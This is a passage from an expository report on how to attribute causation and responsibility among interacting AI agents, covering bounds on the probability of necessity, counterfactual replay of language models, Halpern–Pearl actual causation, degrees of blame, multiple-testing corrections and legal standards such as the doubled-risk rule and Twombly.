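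max(0, p₁ − p₀)/p₁ ≤ probability of necessity ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀)/p₁

If the post can never stop B from acting, the lower bound is the exact answer. Otherwise, a longer record makes the estimates of p₁ and p₀ more precise but doesn't narrow the range between the bounds. Here the range includes 0.5, so the data don't show whether the post was probably necessary.

### Confounding and combined data

These bounds assume no confounding, meaning that whether A posts is unrelated to how B would have acted with or without the post. The assumption fails if, for example, a news story prompts A to post and also makes B more likely to act. In that case, B's behaviour on days when A didn't post doesn't show what B would have done on the other days if A hadn't posted.

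Tian and Pearl show that when confounding is possible, combining observational and experimental data can narrow the probability of necessity, while either kind alone leaves it anywhere from 0 to 1. Suppose A posts on half of all occasions, and B's observed rates of acting are still 0.7 with the post and 0.4 without it. Suppose also that when an experiment randomizes whether the post is present, B acts at a rate of 0.5 without it. This rate averages over the occasions when A would have posted and those when A would not. B's rate on the latter is the observed 0.4, so its rate on the former must be 0.6. Replacing 0.4 with 0.6 in the formula gives bounds of 0.14 and 0.57. If B's experimental rate without the post had instead been 0.3, the bounds would be 0.71 and 1.

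To show how much combining experimental and observational data can help, Tian and Pearl invented figures for a lawsuit over a patient who died after choosing to take a drug. In the experiment, 1.6% of patients died with the drug and 1.4% without it, so ignoring confounding would give a probability of necessity of only 0.125. Among patients who made their own choice, 0.2% of users and 2.8% of non-users died. Half of these patients chose each option, so non-users who died made up 1.4% of everyone. This matches the experimental death rate without the drug, so their deaths account for all those that would have occurred if nobody had taken it. Every user who died would therefore have survived without the drug, and the probability of necessity is 1.

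Li and Pearl's *Probabilities of Causation* (2022) uses a vaccine example to bound a related quantity, the share of people who would avoid infection if vaccinated but not otherwise. With experimental data alone, the share is between 0.05 and 0.52. Adding observational data narrows the range to 0.33–0.41. Li and Pearl expect observational data to help most when both experimental probabilities are near 0.5.

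More detail about each occasion can also narrow the bounds. In *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams*, Xie and Li (2026) search for the smallest and largest answers consistent with everything the analyst knows, including other recorded variables and partial knowledge of what causes what. Suppose B's memory already holds the post's claim on half of all occasions. On those occasions, B acts with probability 0.9 with the post and 0.8 without it. On the other half, the probabilities are 0.5 and 0. The averages are still 0.7 and 0.4, but if there is no confounding, the bounds narrow from 0.43–0.86 to 0.43–0.50.

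An analyst who knows whether B's memory held the claim on that occasion can give a still more specific answer. The probability of necessity is between 0.11 and 0.22 if it did and exactly 1 if it did not.

### Whether the random draw should carry over

Researchers disagree about whether a replay should keep a language model's random draw. Two 2025 papers, one by Chatzi and colleagues and one by Ravfogel and colleagues, proposed keeping it by using Gumbel-max sampling. They wanted counterfactual stability, which means that the output can change only if the new prompt raises another output's probability by a larger factor than the original output's. Suppose a model picks a number from 1 to 1,000, with every number equally likely under both the old and the new prompt. A replay with counterfactual stability always returns the original number, while one with fresh sampling returns it once in 1,000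 replays on average. Keeping the draw also lets researchers compare models with fewer samples.

In *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, Beckers (2025) argues that fresh sampling should be the default. If a model's sampling is meant to be pure chance, its output for one prompt gives no information about what it would have produced for another, so the analyst should run the model again on the new prompt. This also works for models available only through a company's interface, because it doesn't depend on how the sampler works.

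Beckers objects that Gumbel-max replay assumes one can replace a model's sampler without changing the model. Reproducing the real random number generator, the other obvious choice, would make the answer depend on irrelevant details. If the generator is seeded with the time of day, running the prompt an hour later could change the result. Gumbel-max replay also changes probabilities more than counterfactual stability requires. In an example Beckers takes from Lally and colleagues, a new prompt gives two options probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, which already satisfy counterfactual stability, but the replay changes them to 0.35 and 0.65.

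The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Beckers accepts counterfactual stability for some purposes and shows how to impose it without Gumbel-max sampling. According to Beckers, the other researchers also accept that counterfactual stability doesn't suit every situation.

Beckers's approach seems better for an analyst who has B's model and its exact inputs, because then only the sampler's randomness remains. But for an outsider, 0.7 and 0.4 also reflect how B's memory and prompt vary between occasions, and on any given occasion both would have been the same without the post. In the memory example, sampling again with B's memory fixed gives 0.49 on average, not 0.60. An outsider should therefore report the bounds.

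Under Beckers's definition, the analyst resamples only the other agents whose inputs the change affects, and keeps the recorded outputs of the rest.

### Removing messages from a debate

In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) measured how language-model agents behave when other agents' messages are removed from their prompts. Three copies of the same model answered a question independently, then read each other's responses and could revise their answers over three rounds. Agents sometimes change their answers just by reconsidering, so in the comparison runs they received the same prompts without the others' responses. The researchers used 2,400 questions and three small open-weight models.

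Agents often switched answers before writing any reasoning. Batra and colleagues took the responses in which an agent had changed its answer and made the agent answer immediately after reading its prompt. With Qwen3.5-9B, the immediate answer matched the eventual one in 65.4% of cases when the agent had read others' responses, and in 22.3% of cases in the comparison runs. The figures were 52.4% and 35.4% for Llama-3.1-8B, and 48.5% and 12.6% for Gemma-4-E4B.

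They also measured how much a message changed the odds that an agent would switch from its earlier answer to that of an agent who disagreed. Seeing the others' full responses multiplied these odds by about 7 for Qwen and 187 for Gemma. For Qwen, the final answers alone multiplied the odds by 1.8, and the reasoning without the final answers multiplied them by 3.7. The researchers read the probabilities behind these odds directly from the model, so they didn't have to decide whether a random draw should carry over. An investigator could obtain p₁ and p₀ for a post in the same way, but would still need the bounds to say whether the post was necessary on one occasion.

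Over complete debates, reading others' responses made all three agents agree on a wrong answer more often, by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points. Accuracy was only about one point higher than in a vote on the initial answers for two of the models, and the gain for the third was statistically inconclusive. The researchers also calculated how many independent voters the three agents were worth, using the correlation ρ between their correctness:

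effective number of voters = 3/(1 + 2ρ)

On questions where the agents initially disagreed, this number was between 1.02 and 1.07 after twelve rounds of debate, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 without communication.

This is strong evidence that the messages influenced the agents, but it doesn't show which agent influenced which, because the comparison runs removed all the other agents' responses at once. Removing one agent's messages at a time would help, although it could miss influence when two agents had sent the same argument and either message would have been enough to have the effect. The researchers also controlled every prompt, which an outsider studying agents on a public platform can't do.

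### The part of an effect that passes through other agents

A replay gives the total effect of changing A's action, which may include both a direct effect and effects through other agents' reactions. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to isolate the part that passes through chosen agents.

Suppose A kept its usual price, and we want to know how a $2 cut would have affected the average price at the two shops. B would have followed with a $1.20 cut, so the average would have fallen by $1.60. To find the part of that fall that passes through B, we keep A's price as it was but make B charge what it would have charged after A's cut. The average then falls by $0.60, which is the B-specific effect.

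The calculation uses three versions of events. The first is what actually happened. In the second, A acts differently and everyone responds. In the third, A takes its actual action, the chosen agents take their later actions from the second version, and all other agents repeat their recorded actions. The agent-specific effect is the difference in outcome between the third version and the first.

Triantafyllou and colleagues tested the method on simulated patients with sepsis. An AI recommended treatments, and a simulated clinician could override them. In episodes where treatment had failed, the researchers looked for alternative actions that would have raised the chance of success by at least 0.8. With the clinician's trust in the AI set at 0.6, almost 40% of the AI's alternative actions had a clinician-specific effect above 0.75. So when changing the AI's recommendation improved the outcome,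 it was often because the clinician responded differently. Judging the AI by the total effect alone could be misleading in such cases.

Even experimental data can't determine these counterfactual effects without further assumptions. The researchers assume that each variable's possible values have a known order, and that a higher random draw never produces a value lower in that order. The calculation that gave 0.43 for B relies on the same assumption. In another simulation, assuming the wrong order could make the estimates much less accurate.

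### What a replay needs

To replay B's decision, an investigator needs B's policy and everything B used to decide. For a language-model agent, this means the model version, the prompt, the memory and the inputs.

The model version, with its sampling settings, determines the probability of each action. If the company has since updated the model, the replay shows how the new version would respond, not the original. Even with the same version, the replay may need many runs. Tran and Yu found that identical markets often diverged when the models ran through OpenAI's interface.

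The prompt must include any instructions the operator gave B, and the memory must be as it was when B acted. In the memory example, a later snapshot might contain the post's claim only because B had saved it after reading the post. The investigator would then estimate the probability of necessity at 0.11–0.22 when it was really 1.

The inputs are the pages, prices and tool results that B received. A public price history doesn't show which pages B fetched, and those pages may have changed since. Removing A's post may also change what other agents write, and so what B reads later. The investigator would then need the same four things for those agents, even if the agents belong to other companies.

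## Halpern–Pearl actual causation

Even a perfect replay can be misleading about which agent caused an outcome. Suppose agent A marks a product as discontinued in a shared database at 12:00. Agent B has the same news and would have marked the product at 12:01, but finds the mark already there and does nothing. At 12:05, agent C reads the database and cancels all orders for the product. In a replay without A's mark, B marks the product and C still cancels the orders. The probability of necessity for A's mark is therefore zero, even though it is the only mark C saw in the original run.

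Lawyers call the question "would it have happened anyway?" the but-for test. It fails here because A's action forestalled B's. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and shatters it. Billy's aim was just as good, so the bottle would have shattered without Suzy's throw, but most people would still say Suzy broke it. Halpern and Pearl published a definition of actual cause in 2001 by which Suzy's throw is the cause. They revised it in 2005, and Halpern revised it again in 2015.

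### The modified definition

The definition works on a structural causal model. For the database, let each variable be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't: a for A's mark, p for B's plan to mark the product, b for B's mark, and c for C's cancellation. Outside circumstances set a and p to 1. The other two follow from these equations:

b = 1 if p = 1 and a = 0, otherwise 0

c = 1 if a = 1 or b = 1, otherwise 0

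So b = 0 and c = 1. According to Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, an event or set of events X is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. X and the outcome both happened.
2. There is a set W of other variables such that, if we hold W at its actual values and change X, the outcome doesn't happen. (If W is empty, this is the but-for test.)
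3. No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

To test A's mark, we hold b at 0 and change a to 0. Then neither mark exists and c = 0, so A's mark is a cause. B's plan is not a cause, because changing p to 0 leaves A's mark in place, and C still cancels whichever of the other events we hold fixed.

This is convenient for an investigator who has the database's state history but not B's program. A's mark counts as a cause whether or not B had a plan, because it passes the but-for test if B had none and passes with b held at 0 if B had one. The investigator doesn't need to know what B would have done, which the but-for test alone would require, but still has to know that C acts on such marks.

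The verdict also depends on which variables the model contains. A cruder model might leave out b and let C cancel if a = 1 or p = 1. A's mark and B's plan then play identical roles, so the definition can't single out A.

### The 2001 and 2005 versions

The modified definition lets us hold other variables fixed only at their actual values, while the two earlier versions also let us change those values. Under the earlier versions, we could show that A's mark was a cause of the cancellation by supposing that B had no plan, because the cancellation then depends on A.

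But on its own, the same move would make B's plan a cause, because the cancellation depends on that plan if we suppose that A did nothing. The 2001 version rules this out by adding a requirement. The outcome must still happen when the suspected cause is in place and the supposed changes are made, even if we reset any of the remaining variables to their actual values. B's plan doesn't meet this requirement, because C doesn't cancel if A's mark is absent and b is reset to its actual value of 0.

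The 2005 version is stricter, in response to an example by Hopkins and Pearl. A prisoner dies if one person loads a gun and a second fires it, or if a third loads and fires their own gun. In their example, the first person loads, the second doesn't fire, and the third shoots the prisoner. Under the 2001 version, loading the unused gun counts as a cause of death, because we may suppose that the second person fired and the third didn't. The 2005 version requires the outcome to still occur if we make only some of these changes. If we remove only the third person's shot, the prisoner lives, so loading the unused gun no longer counts as a cause.

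The modified definition gives the same answer without the extra requirement, because nobody fired the first gun and under this definition we can't suppose that anyone did. Halpern proves that anything the modified definition counts as part of a cause is also a cause under both earlier versions. The reverse isn't true, so the modified definition is the strictest of the three.

### When either action would have been enough

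Now suppose A and B each post their own notice that the product is discontinued, without checking for the other's. C reads both, and either alone would have been enough for it to cancel.

Under the modified definition, neither notice is a cause by itself. If we remove A's notice, B's is still there, and we may not assume it absent. Removing both prevents the cancellation, so the two notices together are one joint cause, and each is part of it. Under both earlier versions, each notice is a cause. The modified definition distinguishes this case from one in which C needs two notices before it cancels, where each notice would be a cause by itself.

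The verdict again depends on the choice of variables. Suppose the model also contains C's stated reason for cancelling, which can be "A's notice only", "B's notice only" or "both". The actual reason was "both", so "B's notice only" is false, and we may hold it at that value. If we now remove A's notice, none of the three reasons applies and C doesn't cancel. A's notice is therefore a full cause in this model. Halpern defends this result by arguing that someone who includes the mechanism in a model presumably cares which mechanism operated. But two investigators who agree on all the facts can then reach different verdicts.

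Contributions can also differ in size, for example when several agents draw on the same stock. In Halpern's example, one company dumps 100 kg of a pollutant into a river, another dumps 60 kg, and the fish die.

| Amount needed to kill the fish | Modified definition | Earlier versions |
|---|---|---|
| 120 kg | Each company is a cause | Each company is a cause |
| 80 kg | Only the larger polluter is a cause | The smaller one is also a cause if the larger could have dumped, say, 50 kg |
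| 50 kg | The two form a joint cause | Each company is a cause |

### Degrees of responsibility and blame

The definitions return yes or no, but people often want to know how much an action mattered. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, define the degree of responsibility as

1 / (N + 1)

where N is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the action. Anything that isn't a cause has degree 0. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, each supporter has a degree of 1, because any one of them could have changed the result. If the vote is 11–0, five others must switch before one vote becomes decisive, so each supporter has a degree of 1/6.

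For the two notices, N is 1, because the cancellation depends on A's notice once we remove B's. Each agent's degree of responsibility is therefore one half. The modified definition gives the same value, because each notice is one of two events in the joint cause.

Degrees of responsibility needn't add up to 1. Chockler and Halpern give Suzy a degree of 1/2 and Billy 0. Likewise, when A's mark forestalls B's, A has a degree of 1/2 and B has 0. A's degree is below 1 because B was ready to do the same thing.

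All of this assumes we know everything relevant about what happened. Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame allows for uncertainty by averaging the degree of responsibility over the situations the agent thought possible before acting, weighted by their probabilities. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, but only one rifle has live bullets and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

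Suppose A thought there was an 80% chance that B would also post a notice. A's degree of responsibility would be 1/2 if B did and 1 if B didn't, so A's degree of blame is 0.8 × 1/2 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6. Chockler and Halpern add that in law, blame may depend on what an agent should have known rather than what it believed.

### When no record shows what C read

Suppose the database holds both notices, but C may have opened only one and would not have acted without it. The state history is the same in every case, but the verdict on what caused C's action differs.

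| What C read | A's notice | B's notice |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Part of a joint cause, degree 1/2 | Part of a joint cause, degree 1/2 |
| Only A's | Cause, degree 1 | Not a cause, degree 0 |
| Only B's | Not a cause, degree 0 | Cause, degree 1 |

The definition doesn't determine which of these rows is correct, because it takes what C read as given. An investigator without a read record can only average over them. If the probabilities of the three rows are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, A's expected degree of responsibility is 0.5 × 1/2 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.55, and B's is 0.45. Blame is calculated the same way, but this calculation uses the investigator's probabilities rather than A's, so the result doesn't show what A should have foreseen.

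The probabilities have to come from other evidence. If C cancelled at 12:00:30 and B posted its notice at 12:01, C can't have read B's. If the investigator has C's program, running it many times on the same database would show how often it opens each notice. Without such evidence, A's expected degree could be anything from 0 to 1.

An average also hides whether one agent or both caused the cancellation. Suppose C read exactly one notice, and it was equally likely to be A's or B's. A and B then each have an expected degree of one half, the same as when C read both, even though one of them caused the cancellation alone and the other had nothing to do with it.

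### Agents that react to one another

The modified definition can also give odd results when one agent responds to another's action. Suppose shop B always charges $1 less than shop A. A charges $40 for a kettle, B charges $39, and a customer buys from B. If we hold B's price at $39 and lower A's to $38, A wins the sale. Under this definition, A's price is therefore a cause of the lost sale, although B would have undercut any price A chose.

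Triantafyllou and colleagues make this objection with a story in which a bodyguard can put an antidote in the victim's water or wine, and an assassin sees the choice and poisons the other drink. The bodyguard picks the water, the assassin poisons the wine, and the victim dies. The assassin's action is a cause, but the modified definition also counts the bodyguard's, because the victim would have lived if the antidote had been in the wine and the assassin had still poisoned the wine. Triantafyllou and colleagues find this wrong, since the bodyguard had no control over the outcome.

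Their own definition has two steps. The first is to find a minimal set of actions that would have had to be held fixed or changed to prevent the outcome. The second is to compare what each agent in the set knew when it acted with what it would have known in the altered history. Actions whose agents had the same information in both histories form the cause, and the rest are background conditions, called a contingency.

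In the poisoning story, changing the assassin's action is enough to save the victim, so the bodyguard's action is not included in the set. Likewise, only B's price is a cause of the lost kettle sale. In the database example, preventing the cancellation requires removing A's mark and keeping B inactive. With those changes, A would have had the same information, but B would have seen an unmarked product. A's mark is therefore the cause and B's inaction is a background condition, which agrees with Halpern's verdict.

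This is a good fix for agents that watch each other, but an investigator also has to know what each agent knew at each step, which is close to needing the missing read record.

Triantafyllou and colleagues also object to Chockler and Halpern's usual method of calculating responsibility. Suppose an assassin poisons a drink but would otherwise have tried again later. Saving the victim requires preventing both attempts, so the assassin's degree of responsibility falls from 1 to 1/2. An agent could therefore reduce its responsibility by planning more misdeeds. Their method doesn't count the additional changes to an agent's own actions, which restores the degree to 1. It also averages over many causes of the same outcome, whereas Chockler and Halpern's uses only the cause that gives the highest degree.

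To see how much these choices matter, the researchers simulated a card game, Goofspiel, with two teams of two players. In each round, the team that plays the higher cards wins a prize. The researchers then looked for the actions that caused one team's failure to win in each of 250 games, which had four to eight rounds. In the six-round version, that team took 12 actions. In most of those games, the actions identified under the modified definition included at least two that the team's players would not have faced given the same information.

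Correcting the definition's results changed the two players' degrees of responsibility. The largest combined change in any game was between 50% and 112%, depending on the attribution method. The total can exceed 100% because it adds both players' changes. For Chockler and Halpern's method, removing causes with superfluous background conditions changed the degrees in only one of the 250 games.

The simulation shows that the choice of definition can greatly change who appears responsible. It can't show which definition is right, because the game has no independent record of the true causes. The researchers also knew every player's policy and all the random draws, and they used the Gumbel-max assumption to decide how those draws would carry over to an altered game.

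### Normality as a repair

Another way to deal with odd verdicts is to exclude far-fetched alternatives. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews one such refinement, which considers what is normal or typical.

The normality refinement helps with a different story about a bodyguard. The bodyguard puts an antidote in the victim's coffee. The assassin then adds poison, but only because the antidote is there and will make the bodyguard look good. The victim survives. All three versions of the definition count the antidote as a cause of survival, because the victim would have died if we removed the antidote and held the poison in place. But without the antidote, the assassin would not have added the poison. The refinement ignores any alternative less normal than what actually happened. An assassin who adds poison without the antidote is less normal because that contradicts the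 story, so the antidote no longer counts as a cause.

The repair doesn't work for the example of the water and the wine. Triantafyllou and colleagues point out that, given what the assassin wants, it would be abnormal for the antidote and the poison to end up in the same drink. Excluding that alternative removes the bodyguard's action from the list of causes, but it also removes the assassin's, so nobody counts as having caused the death.

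The database example has the same problem. A's mark counts as a cause because of an alternative in which B plans to mark the product, finds it unmarked and still does nothing, which contradicts B's program. Chockler and Halpern raise a similar doubt about an alternative in which Billy's perfectly accurate throw misses the bottle. For software agents, "normal" most naturally means that each agent follows its program. But if we exclude every alternative in which an agent departs from its program, the definition reduces to the but-for test for those agents, and A is no longer a cause. An analyst who uses normality therefore needs a separate reason to allow some departures and exclude others.

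### Feedback and the cost of computing

Halpern's definition requires an acyclic model, whose variables can be ordered so that none affects an earlier one. A model of two shops that respond to each other's prices is acyclic only if it has a separate price variable for each shop at each hour. Halpern notes that adding time to the bottle example in this way does not essentially change the analysis. Triantafyllou and colleagues also use separate variables for each agent's observations, information and actions at each point in time.

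This only works if the record shows the order of events. In the database example, the verdict depends on A's mark coming before B's, so the timestamps must be accurate enough to show which came first.

Unrolling also creates many variables. Two shops that set prices hourly have 48 price variables in a day. To test whether one price caused another, an analyst may have to consider holding fixed any of the 2⁴⁶ (about 70 trillion) combinations of the other 46. The analyst can skip prices set before the suspected cause, since changing the cause wouldn't affect them, but the number of combinations still doubles with each later price.

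Halpern proves that deciding whether a single event is a cause is NP-complete under the modified definition. We can quickly check a proposed set of variables to hold fixed, but finding the right set may take a very long search. The problem is harder under the 2001 definition, because checking each proposed set requires another search to confirm that the outcome still occurs under every possible reset. If a cause consists of several events, we must also check that no smaller subset of them is a cause. In their search for causes in the card game, Triantafyllou and colleagues tried all alternative actions but limited each cause and its background conditions to four actions.

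### Strategic and nondeterministic settings

The definitions so far assume that causes fully determine their effects. *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2025) allows an equation to return several possible values. Its definition removes selected links from the model and leaves open the values those links would have helped determine. An event is a cause if, in some permitted simplification of the model, the outcome might not have happened without it.

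In the database example, we can remove the link from B's mark to C. In the simplified equation, C cancels if A marked the product, and may or may not cancel if A didn't. Without A's mark, C might not have cancelled, so the mark is a cause. When A and B both post notices, the same reasoning makes each notice a cause by itself, whereas under Halpern's modified definition neither is.

Beckers thinks researchers have relied too much on intuitions about examples, and that these intuitions are often subjective. Beckers instead starts from the purpose of causal statements, which on this view is to communicate and learn how a system works. The criticism is fair, because each new example in this field tends to produce a new definition. But Beckers also defends the resulting definition by checking it against familiar examples, so intuitions still play a part.

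In *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems*, Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani (2025) turn an acyclic causal model into a game in which agents choose their actions in order. They show that a group's choice is a cause under the modified definition if and only if the group had a strategy to prevent the outcome, provided that the other agents act as the causal model prescribes. For A's mark in the database, this equivalence can hold only if B's inaction counts as part of what the model prescribes, because A could not have prevented the cancellation if B had followed its program.

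Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, measure responsibility when actions have uncertain effects. Two vehicles approach a snowy junction and neither brakes, so they collide. If it had braked, the first would have failed to stop with probability 0.2, and the second with probability 0.6. A collision happens only if neither stops. The calculation takes each group of vehicles, keeps its behaviour as it was, and lets the others do their best to avoid a collision:

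- Both vehicles keep going: the probability of a collision is 1.
- Only the first keeps going: 0.6.
- Only the second keeps going: 0.2.
- Both brake: 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12.

The Shapley value then averages how much each vehicle's decision raises this probability, over the two orders in which we can add the vehicles:

first vehicle: ½ × (0.6 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.2) = 0.64

second vehicle: ½ × (0.2 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.6) = 0.24

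The first vehicle is more responsible because it had the better chance of stopping. The two values add up to 0.88, the part of the risk that the vehicles could have avoided.

This method evaluates strategies rather than what happened on one occasion. In the database example, A's strategy is enough to ensure the cancellation, and so is B's strategy of marking the product if A hasn't. The formula therefore gives each of them one half, although B never wrote anything. That may help someone decide which agents to redesign, but it doesn't identify whose mark led C to cancel.

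Some effects also build up gradually between actions. Khan, Mehmood and Zilles (2026), in *On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains*, use the example of a nuclear reactor whose core warms by 35 degrees a second if a pipe bursts, 55 if the cooling fails, and 100 if both happen. They give two definitions, which they prove equivalent, for finding which action in an ordered list directly caused an effect such as overheating. They also show that the cause passes a modified but-for test, in which the effect no longer follows if we remove both the cause and any actions it forestalled from the list. A state history can supply such a list, but the analyst also needs the rules for how the system changes between actions.

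Fatemi and Gowda (2024), in *A Dynamical View of the Question of Why*, try to do without a causal model. They argue that even experts struggle to construct one for a complex system, and that outside interventions are often impossible. They use reinforcement learning to estimate the minimum probability of an outcome over all future courses of action. They count an event as a cause if it raises this minimum, the rise lasts until the outcome occurs, and the variables that changed in the event contributed enough to the rise.

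Forestalled causes are still a problem for this approach. If the analyst treats B as a fixed part of the environment, B was certain to mark the product anyway. The minimum probability of a cancellation was already 1 before A acted, so A's mark couldn't raise it and doesn't count as a cause. The mark counts as a cause only if the analyst treats B's behaviour as open to choice. The method also assumes the analyst can observe or reconstruct the system's full state, which for agent C includes what it has read.

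## False links and the standard of proof

An analyst who suspects that one agent follows another can test that pair. Without a specific suspicion, the analyst may test every pair of agents, and then most of the reported links can be false even if the test performs exactly as specified.

### Testing every pair

Suppose a platform has 200 agents. Each could influence any of the other 199, so there are 200 × 199 = 39,800 directed pairs. If 100 of these links are real, and the test detects 80% of real links with a false-positive rate of 5%, it returns on average

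0.80 × 100 = 80 real links

0.05 × 39,700 = 1,985 false links

Only 3.9% of the reported links are real. A positive result multiplies the odds that a link is real by 0.80/0.05 = 16, but those odds start at 1 to 397, so they rise only to about 1 to 25.

The easiest remedy is to test fewer pairs. If the agents sell in 20 product categories with ten sellers each, and sellers follow only rivals in their own category, the analyst needs to test only 20 × 10 × 9 = 1,800 pairs. The same test then returns 80 real links and 85 false ones. The analyst has to choose the categories before seeing the results, because categories drawn around the strongest correlations would bring back the false links.

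### Corrections and what they cost

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 39,800 tests here, a link needs a p-value below 0.05/39,800, or about 0.0000013, which keeps the chance of reporting any false links to at most 5%.

The Bonferroni correction also rejects most real links. A link that passes the ordinary test 80% of the time lies, on average, 2.8 standard errors from zero, as in the coin-toss calculation. The same link passes the Bonferroni threshold of 4.85 standard errors only 2% of the time.

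The statisticians Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed a more lenient goal, which is to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported links that are false. Their procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which

k-th smallest p-value ≤ 0.05 × k/39,800

The procedure then reports the first k links. Its threshold equals Bonferroni's when k = 1 and loosens as more links qualify.

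The table gives approximate averages, assuming that all 100 real links are equally strong and that the test statistics are normally distributed.

| Correction | Real links found | False links | Real links found with four times the data | False links with four times the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 1,985 | 100 | 1,985 |
| Bonferroni | 2 | 0.05 | 78 | 0.05 |
| False discovery rate of 5% | 4 | 0.2 | 96 | 5 |

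With the original record, controlling the false discovery rate hardly helps, because too few links are strong enough to loosen the threshold. With four times the data, controlling it finds 18 more real links than Bonferroni but also lets in about five false ones. This is worthwhile for an investigator who will check every link anyway, but less so for someone about to accuse a named company.

The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee requires tests that are independent or positively related in a particular way, and tests on pairs that share an agent may not meet either condition. A version that allows any kind of dependence makes the threshold about 11 times stricter here. A shuffling test with 200 shuffles can't produce a p-value below 1/201, and reaching the Bonferroni threshold would take about 800,000 shuffles for each pair.

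These corrections deal only with chance, and they assume each p-value is valid. They can't fix a test that flags nearly every pair of learning agents that never met. They also don't remove the false link in the common-cost case, which is typically more than seven standard errors from zero after 100 hours, well past Bonferroni's threshold.

### Calibration on a partly logged system

An analyst can measure a method's real error rates when part of the system has call and read records. Suppose one operator runs 20 of the 200 agents and logs everything they send and fetch. These agents form 380 directed pairs. The analyst applies the method to their public traces alone, then checks the results against the logs.

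Suppose the operator has established that 30 of the 380 possible links are real. The method reports 24 of them, along with 35 of the other 350. Its detection rate is 80%, but its false-positive rate is 10%, double the advertised rate.

Those two rates may carry over to the unlogged pairs, but the share of reported links that are real will not. In the logged part, 24 of the 59 reported links are real, or 41%. If the remaining 39,420 pairs contain 70 real links, the same rates would lead the analyst to report 56 real links and 3,935 false ones, so only 1.4% of the reported links would be real. The analyst also can't reliably estimate the number of real links among the unlogged pairs by subtracting the expected false ones, because the 10% rate has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, or about 630 pairs, which is nine times the number of real links.

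The logs are also imperfect as ground truth. A call record shows that a message was sent, but not whether it changed anything, and two agents that never called each other may still interact through prices. The operator can settle such cases by randomising its own agents' actions. Pairs of agents from separate markets can serve as known non-links, but they have fewer common causes than agents in one market, so testing on them may make the method look better than it is.

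Error rates measured on logged pairs of agents apply to unlogged pairs only if the two groups are similar in everything that affects those rates, including reaction times, sampling, learning and hidden common causes. Agents run by one operator often share a base model and instructions, so their error rates may not hold for other operators' agents. Ordinary bidders in the block-building auctions were so highly correlated that a threshold calibrated on less dependent agents would have flagged many of them. A useful check is to calibrate on one logged operator's agents and test on another's. If the rates differ, there is little reason to trust them for a third operator.

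It would be better for an authority with the power to demand logs to pick 20 of the 200 agents at random and obtain their read records. Each record covers what one agent read from the other 199, so the 20 records would cover 3,980 pairs. The measured rates would then apply to the whole platform within a margin of error. But only about ten of those pairs would have real links, so the estimate of the detection rate would be rough.

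### More likely than not

In most civil cases, claimants must show that their account is more likely than not, which people usually read as a probability above 50%. A link from the uncorrected list, at 3.9%, falls far short. But suppose other evidence, such as a settings file that lists A among the rivals B monitors, had put the probability of a link between A and B at 10% before the test. The same positive result would then raise it to 64%.

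Even a link that is certainly real may not explain what happened on one occasion. Epidemiologists have the same difficulty. *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011), a chapter of a manual for American judges, distinguishes general causation, whether a substance can cause a disease, from specific causation, whether it did so in a particular person.

Courts have often bridged the gap with the doubled-risk rule. If the relative risk, RR, is how many times more common an outcome is with the suspected cause than without it, then

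probability of causation = 1 − 1/RR

The probability of causation exceeds 50% when the relative risk (RR) exceeds 2. If B cuts its price on 60% of occasions after A does and on 20% otherwise, RR is 3. Of every 60 cuts that follow A's, 20 would have happened anyway, so the probability of causation is 40/60, or 67%. Schachtman Law's *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks to Infer Specific Causation* lists American rulings on this rule. In *Pozefsky v. Baxter* (2001), the court excluded an expert's opinion on causation and noted that epidemiological evidence needs a relative risk above 2.

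The main objection is that the formula gives only a lower bound. *Epidemiological evidence in law* (Broadbent, 2015) makes this point about a South Korean Supreme Court decision on smoking and lung cancer. If smokers are 20 times as likely to get the disease, the probability that smoking caused a typical smoker's cancer is at least 95%. But a relative risk below 2 doesn't show that causation is unlikely, because smoking can cause cancer even in someone who would have developed it anyway. A's mark in the shared database was the same kind of cause, because B would have left its mark if A hadn't.

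The formula also gives the lower bound on the probability of necessity. In the earlier example, where the post raised B's chance of acting from 0.4 to 0.7, RR is 1.75, so the probability of necessity is at least 0.43 and could be as high as 0.86. A court that requires a doubled risk would reject a claim that may well be true.

Comparing only whether events happen, and not when, can also hide causation. *Years of Life Lost due to exposure* gives an example with two exposed people, each of whom has an unexposed twin. One exposed person dies during the study, and their twin dies later in the study. The other pair survives. The risk is one half in each group, so RR is 1 and the formula gives zero, although the exposure brought one death forward. Daily price data would likewise miss A's influence if A's price cut made B cut its price at ten o'clock instead of four on the same day.

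The rule can also err in the claimant's favour, because it attributes the whole increase in risk to the suspected cause. In the common-cost case with normally distributed prices, A has no influence on B, yet B's price is above its usual level in 70.5% of hours after A's was above its own, and in 29.5% of hours otherwise. The risk more than doubles, and the formula gives 58%.

### Parallel prices and agreements

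Proof of influence isn't enough in American price-fixing cases, because section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements, and a company may lawfully decide on its own to match a rival's prices. The leading decision on parallel conduct is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bell Atlantic Corp. v. Twombly* (2007). Telephone and internet subscribers had sued four regional telephone companies for allegedly conspiring to hold back new competitors and stay out of each other's territories. Their evidence was that the companies had behaved alike.

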